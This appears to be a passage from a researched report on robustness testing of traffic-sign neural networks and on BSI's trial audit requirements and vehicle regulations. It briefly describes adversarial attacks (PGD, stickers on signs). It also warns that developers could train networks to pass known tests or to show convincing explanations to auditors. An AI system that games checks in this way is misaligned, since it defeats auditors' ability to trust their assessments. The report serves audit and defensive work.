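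Natural disturbances can also affect a whole vehicle differently from a network alone. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of disturbance to camera and laser-scanner data, first on recordings and then, where the computation was fast enough, in a full-size car on a real street. With one image filter, the steering network's average error on recordings was small, but at the highest setting the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops caused a much larger error on recordings, yet the car completed the route. Unlike an error in reading a sign, a steering error changes the images the camera records next, so the gap between results on recordings and on the road may be smaller for sign recognition. Even so, the study is a good reason to check results from recorded images with tests on the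 road.

A car can also reject a doubtful image and wait for the next one. Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, simulated camera failures in images from two public data sets and compared five ways of preventing errors. Programs that detect damaged images or likely misclassifications caught a large share of the errors in advance, but they also discarded some images that the network would have classified correctly. This does little harm if a clear image follows a moment later, but in night rain or with a dirty lens, the car may reject one image after another and pass the sign without reading it.

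Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained a network on the kinds of images that cause trouble, a remedy that the 2021 paper only proposes. They added artificially disturbed images to the steering network's training data and drove the car with mud on the windscreen, in glare and on wet roads. The retrained network coped better with these real conditions and drove as well as before in normal ones. They made only three runs per condition, all on a single street.

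## From a test method to audit requirements at BSI

Berghoff and colleagues concluded from their 2021 results that safety-critical AI needs test criteria, which still have to be developed, and that compliance must be compulsory. Their scores show why voluntary tests would be a weak safeguard. A company that chose its own tests could report the pre-trained network's almost perfect score on hue and leave out its near-total failure under L∞ changes.

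Compulsory tests also have a drawback, because developers who know the test can train for it. A network trained on simulated rain may pass a rain test without recognizing signs any better in snow.

The 2021 paper measures robustness but does not set a pass mark, and an auditor cannot decide from a score alone whether to approve a network. She first has to know the operating conditions, because a system sold only for motorways in daylight need not read signs by headlight. She also needs a pass mark and limits on the changes the network must withstand, such as how hard it rains. For deliberate attacks, she has to assume a particular attacker, because anyone can put a printed sticker on a sign, but changing the pixels inside a car's computer requires far more access.

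### Fifty requirements

BSI started work on these decisions in 2022 with AIMobilityAuditPrep, a preparatory project with the car parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT). Silke Bargstädt-Franke, a head of department at BSI, said BSI chose these partners because "testing standards cannot be developed on paper" (eeNews Europe, *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*). BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) presents the final results, which cover only certain aspects of AI in cars.

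Alagarswamy, Berghoff and six colleagues, all from the three organisations, described the work in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* at a security conference in 2023. Von Twickel is a co-author, but the paper credits the main contribution to Thora Markert of TÜViT and Fabian Woitschek of ZF.

The group wrote 50 audit requirements, conditions that an auditor can check through tests or evidence. They cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over a system's whole life, but not fairness or privacy. Many build on ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which was written for conventional software.

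ISO 26262 assigns each function a risk level from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well the driver can control it and how badly it could injure someone. How strongly the standard recommends each safety measure depends on this level. Alagarswamy and colleagues graded their 50 requirements in the same way, so an auditor can select those that fit a system's risk.

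They discuss three requirements in detail:

- Requirement 7: performance must stay within the allowed worst-case error.
- Requirement 30: the data sets for training, testing and evaluation must be independent of each other.
- Requirement 33: the developers must explain the model's decisions, so that an auditor can compare the trained model with its intended design.

The first adapts existing stress tests and tests with deliberately introduced faults. The third replaces a test in which engineers run both a design model and the finished code and compare the results. A neural network has no code that specifies how to recognise a stop sign, so the group asked for explanations instead.

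All three requirements are highly recommended at every risk level, so a stricter standard for a more dangerous function would have to come from the details, such as a higher pass threshold.

### The choice of a traffic sign assistant

To try out the requirements, the group compared ten uses of AI in cars, from collision avoidance to driver monitoring. They rated each on safety relevance, complexity, ease of attack, the resources needed to build an example, and how far the results would carry over to other uses.

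They dropped route planning, driver monitoring and behaviour prediction because direct attacks on the AI seemed unrealistic. They also dropped collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation, which typically need larger models and have less suitable public data. That left lane keeping, road user detection and a traffic sign assistant, which shows the driver the signs that currently apply.

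The assistant has the lowest safety relevance of the three, since it does not control the car. The group chose it because it was the simplest and needed the fewest resources, which let them test more requirements. This is reasonable for a first trial, but it means they tried the audit where an error matters least. The group assumed risk level A, which might apply if another system used the recognised signs to regulate the car's speed.

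### The trial audit

The group trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on GTSRB. Von Twickel reports a standard accuracy of more than 99%. Unlike the two networks in the 2021 study, it was not trained on altered images. It also classified only cropped signs, because the group assumed that another part of the car had already found them.

To audit each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the procedure, and gives a verdict of pass or fail.

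For requirement 7, the group chose a threshold of more than 90% accuracy in heavy rain. They used a public software library to add artificial rain to 2,580 images. The network classified 2,031 of them correctly (78.72%), fewer than the 2,323 needed to pass.

This test is milder than the term "worst-case error" implies, because it reports the average accuracy in the worst type of weather. A robustness score calculated as in the 2021 study, using the worst rain pattern for each image, would probably be lower.

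The group then replaced the rain with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial attack. PGD alters an image in many small steps to cause a misclassification, while keeping the total change to each pixel value within a fixed bound. The network classified 552 of the 2,580 images (21.40%) correctly and failed again.

The bound was 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, the attack could change each by about 76 of the 255 steps, roughly five times the widest bound in the GTSRB problems of the 2026 verification contest. Almost any ordinary network would fail such a test, so failing it does little to distinguish this network from others. A fifth of the images survived, which is surprising. The search may have been weak, or the bound may have used another scale. An audit requirement would have to specify the bound, its scale and the strength of the search, because two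 auditors could otherwise both run "a PGD attack" and get very different results.

The attacker must also know the network's parameters and be able to alter the digital image inside the car. Alagarswamy and colleagues note that physical attacks, made on the road, are the larger threat and more important to test.

The network passed requirement 30 because the source code split the images into three separate sets, which also appeared to be independent and similarly distributed. However, a random split of GTSRB's training images could put nearly identical pictures of the same sign in different sets, which would then not be independent. The group warns against this and recommends using different recordings, but the paper does not describe how they split the images.

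### What would justify 90%

Alagarswamy and colleagues say that 90% is an example and that experts would have to justify the figure for a real system. They reason that heavy rain is common in Germany and that 90% is still reliable enough for an assistant. They do not base the figure on accident data or a study of drivers.

A justification would have to start from the harm an error causes. If the car only displays the sign, the driver can look at the road and ignore a wrong reading, but misreading one sign in ten could be intolerable if the car adjusts its speed to the reading.

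It would also have to consider how the car combines its images. For example, a car could take five images of a sign and accept the answer that at least three of them give. If the network classifies each image correctly with a probability of 78.72%, independently of the others, at least three classifications are correct in 93.2% of cases. A system using the network that failed the audit could then meet the 90% threshold. But if rain spoils all five images in the same way, voting does not help and the figure stays at 78.72%. Real cars probably fall between these two cases.

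A network with a high average score can also have a dangerous weakness. The 2,580 images amount to exactly 60 for each of the 43 classes, which suggests that the group sampled every class equally. If so, a network could misread every image in four classes, including the stop sign, and still pass with a score of 39/43, or 90.7%. Separate thresholds for the most important signs would prevent this.

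A single threshold for both rain and attacks is also hard to justify. Rain affects signs regardless of their importance, so an average over many signs is a useful estimate of how often the assistant fails. That average is a poor measure of the danger from an attacker, who chooses which sign to change and how.

### What a pass on explanations proves

For requirement 33, the group specified that the network's decision must depend on the sign's symbol, colour or shape. To check this, they used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions of an image contributed most to the network's answer and marks them in red. They examined 60 random images from each class and judged the requirement met because the red regions lay in the centre.

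This check can catch some serious faults. If a network recognises yield signs by a photographer's tag at the edge of the picture, the edge would probably show red. But GTSRB images are cropped around the sign, so a red centre shows little more than that the network relies on the sign and not on the background. The network could still be using some accidental detail beside the digits on a speed limit sign instead of the digits themselves. The same network had failed in rain and under attack, so sensible-looking explanations are no evidence of robustness.

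The authors rated the testability of this requirement as medium, compared with high for the other two. BSI has since become more sceptical of explanation methods. Its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) covers methods that, like Grad-CAM, calculate an explanation after the network has decided. It describes problems that make their secure and reliable use in assessments questionable. Langer and Markert, two of the TÜViT employees who worked on the trial audit, also co-wrote *A View on Vulnerabilites* with Pachl and colleagues, about the security weaknesses of explanation methods.

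The word "adversarial" matters because a company under audit wants to pass. If it knows which explanation method the auditor will use, it can train a network to produce convincing red regions while the decision depends on something else. An auditor therefore has good reason to investigate when an explanation looks wrong, but should give little weight to a convincing one when reaching a verdict.

### Von Twickel's position and the case for general rules

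In June 2023, von Twickel presented the trial audit as part of a broader plan at a Brussels conference of ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. He argued that an auditor has to examine AI over its whole life cycle and treat it as part of a larger system with a particular use. The whole life cycle matters, he reasoned, because a network depends on its training data and nobody can check its behaviour on every input. In his view, the methods and tools for such audits either did not exist yet or were not practical enough.

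As a remedy, he proposed a modular catalogue of requirements with a matching set of test tools. BSI would try out general requirements in fields such as cars, healthcare, finance and biometrics, then use what it learned to improve them. He also listed what was still missing, including shared data, databases of test scenarios and simulations. Without these, the results of different audits are hard to compare.

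He tracked progress with a table called the certification readiness matrix. It lists the phases of a system's life along one side and technical aspects such as robustness and security along the other, so each cell can show how ready one aspect is for an audit in one phase. The matrix comes from *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a white paper by BSI, the TÜV association and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, which listed von Twickel as one of three contacts. Each use has its own matrix, updated as research advances, and comparing them shows where a method that works for traffic signs is still missing for, say, medical images.

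The EU's AI Act sets general rules across all sectors, and there is a good case for this approach. Tampering with training data is a danger in hospitals as well as in cars. General rules also cover new uses for which nobody has yet written a catalogue of requirements, and a company that sells to several industries doesn't have to prove the same thing for each one. If every sector had to wait for its own project, many systems would reach the market before there were requirements for them.

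Alagarswamy and colleagues rated how much effort it takes to adapt each of the 50 requirements to a new use. Their ratings suggest which requirements can be set by a general rule and which need details specific to the use. Independent data sets need only minor adaptation, so a general rule can require them. The allowed worst-case error needs major adaptation, because "heavy rain" and "90%" mean nothing for a system that approves loans. A general rule can require a company to define and justify its worst case, but someone who knows the use has to supply the numbers. Von Twickel's modular catalogue can include both the general rules and the numbers for each use.

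### From guideline to law

According to B2B Cyber Security, the follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to run until September 2024, again with ZF and TÜViT. Von Twickel said in 2023 that the project aimed to test more complex systems, including some of industrial quality, check how well current defences work, and write a technical guideline for the official approval of vehicles.

In January 2025, BSI brought such a guideline to Geneva, to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) working party on automated vehicles, which prepares international vehicle rules. Its title, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), indicates that it covers how to derive requirements and evaluate them in practice, which fits von Twickel's view that requirements depend on the use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in vehicles* lists it under an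 agenda item for exchanging views, so it was submitted for discussion, not for a vote. BSI is the only named author, and it is unknown whether von Twickel contributed.

BSI has also pursued the general approach. In July 2026, it published a draft of the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5) and invited comments until the end of August. The audit method follows C5, BSI's existing catalogue for cloud services. *A5* (2026), an account by the security consultancy usd, describes the first criteria as a baseline for any AI system, whatever its technology or use. Such a baseline cannot contain a rain test for traffic signs, but BSI could add modules for particular uses later.

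Publishing a catalogue does not by itself make anyone comply with it. BSI's earlier *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, for example, explains that BSI neither selects the auditors nor receives their reports, and that customers have to analyse the reports themselves. If A5 works the same way, it will give auditors a common standard but will not impose the compulsory criteria that Berghoff and colleagues wanted.

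Binding rules for self-driving vehicles are coming. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists the main duties. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.

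The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date the rules take effect. In *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, ERTICO expected this about a month after adoption. The later date is more plausible for the binding UN regulation, because the United Nations (2026) was still notifying countries of the text on 30 July, and a country can object or decline to apply it.

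These duties concern the whole vehicle and do not include a minimum robustness score for a neural network inside it, although a manufacturer could use such scores as evidence in its safety case. The new rules do not cover the traffic sign assistant from BSI's trial, because it only informs a human driver.

Other rules do not fill the gap. UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cyber security is in force, but in 2023 von Twickel described it as a rule about organisational processes, with few features specific to AI. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but it leaves cars mostly to the law on vehicle approval. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

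UNECE has discussed AI in vehicles separately. In June 2024, its World Forum adopted a document that, according to UNECE's summary, recommends validating AI systems before use. A working group on AI followed in March 2025. In January 2026, the group was still working on definitions and a collection of use cases, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*.

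Retraining would add to the work of any future audit. Under a document catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained safety system counts as a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate and assess again. The loop of testing and retraining that Berghoff and colleagues proposed would then require a new assessment before each improved network was used on the road.

The new driving regulations will also change. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the responsible UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. Those amendments could make robustness tests for a vehicle's neural networks compulsory if the member countries agree on what to test and what counts as a pass.
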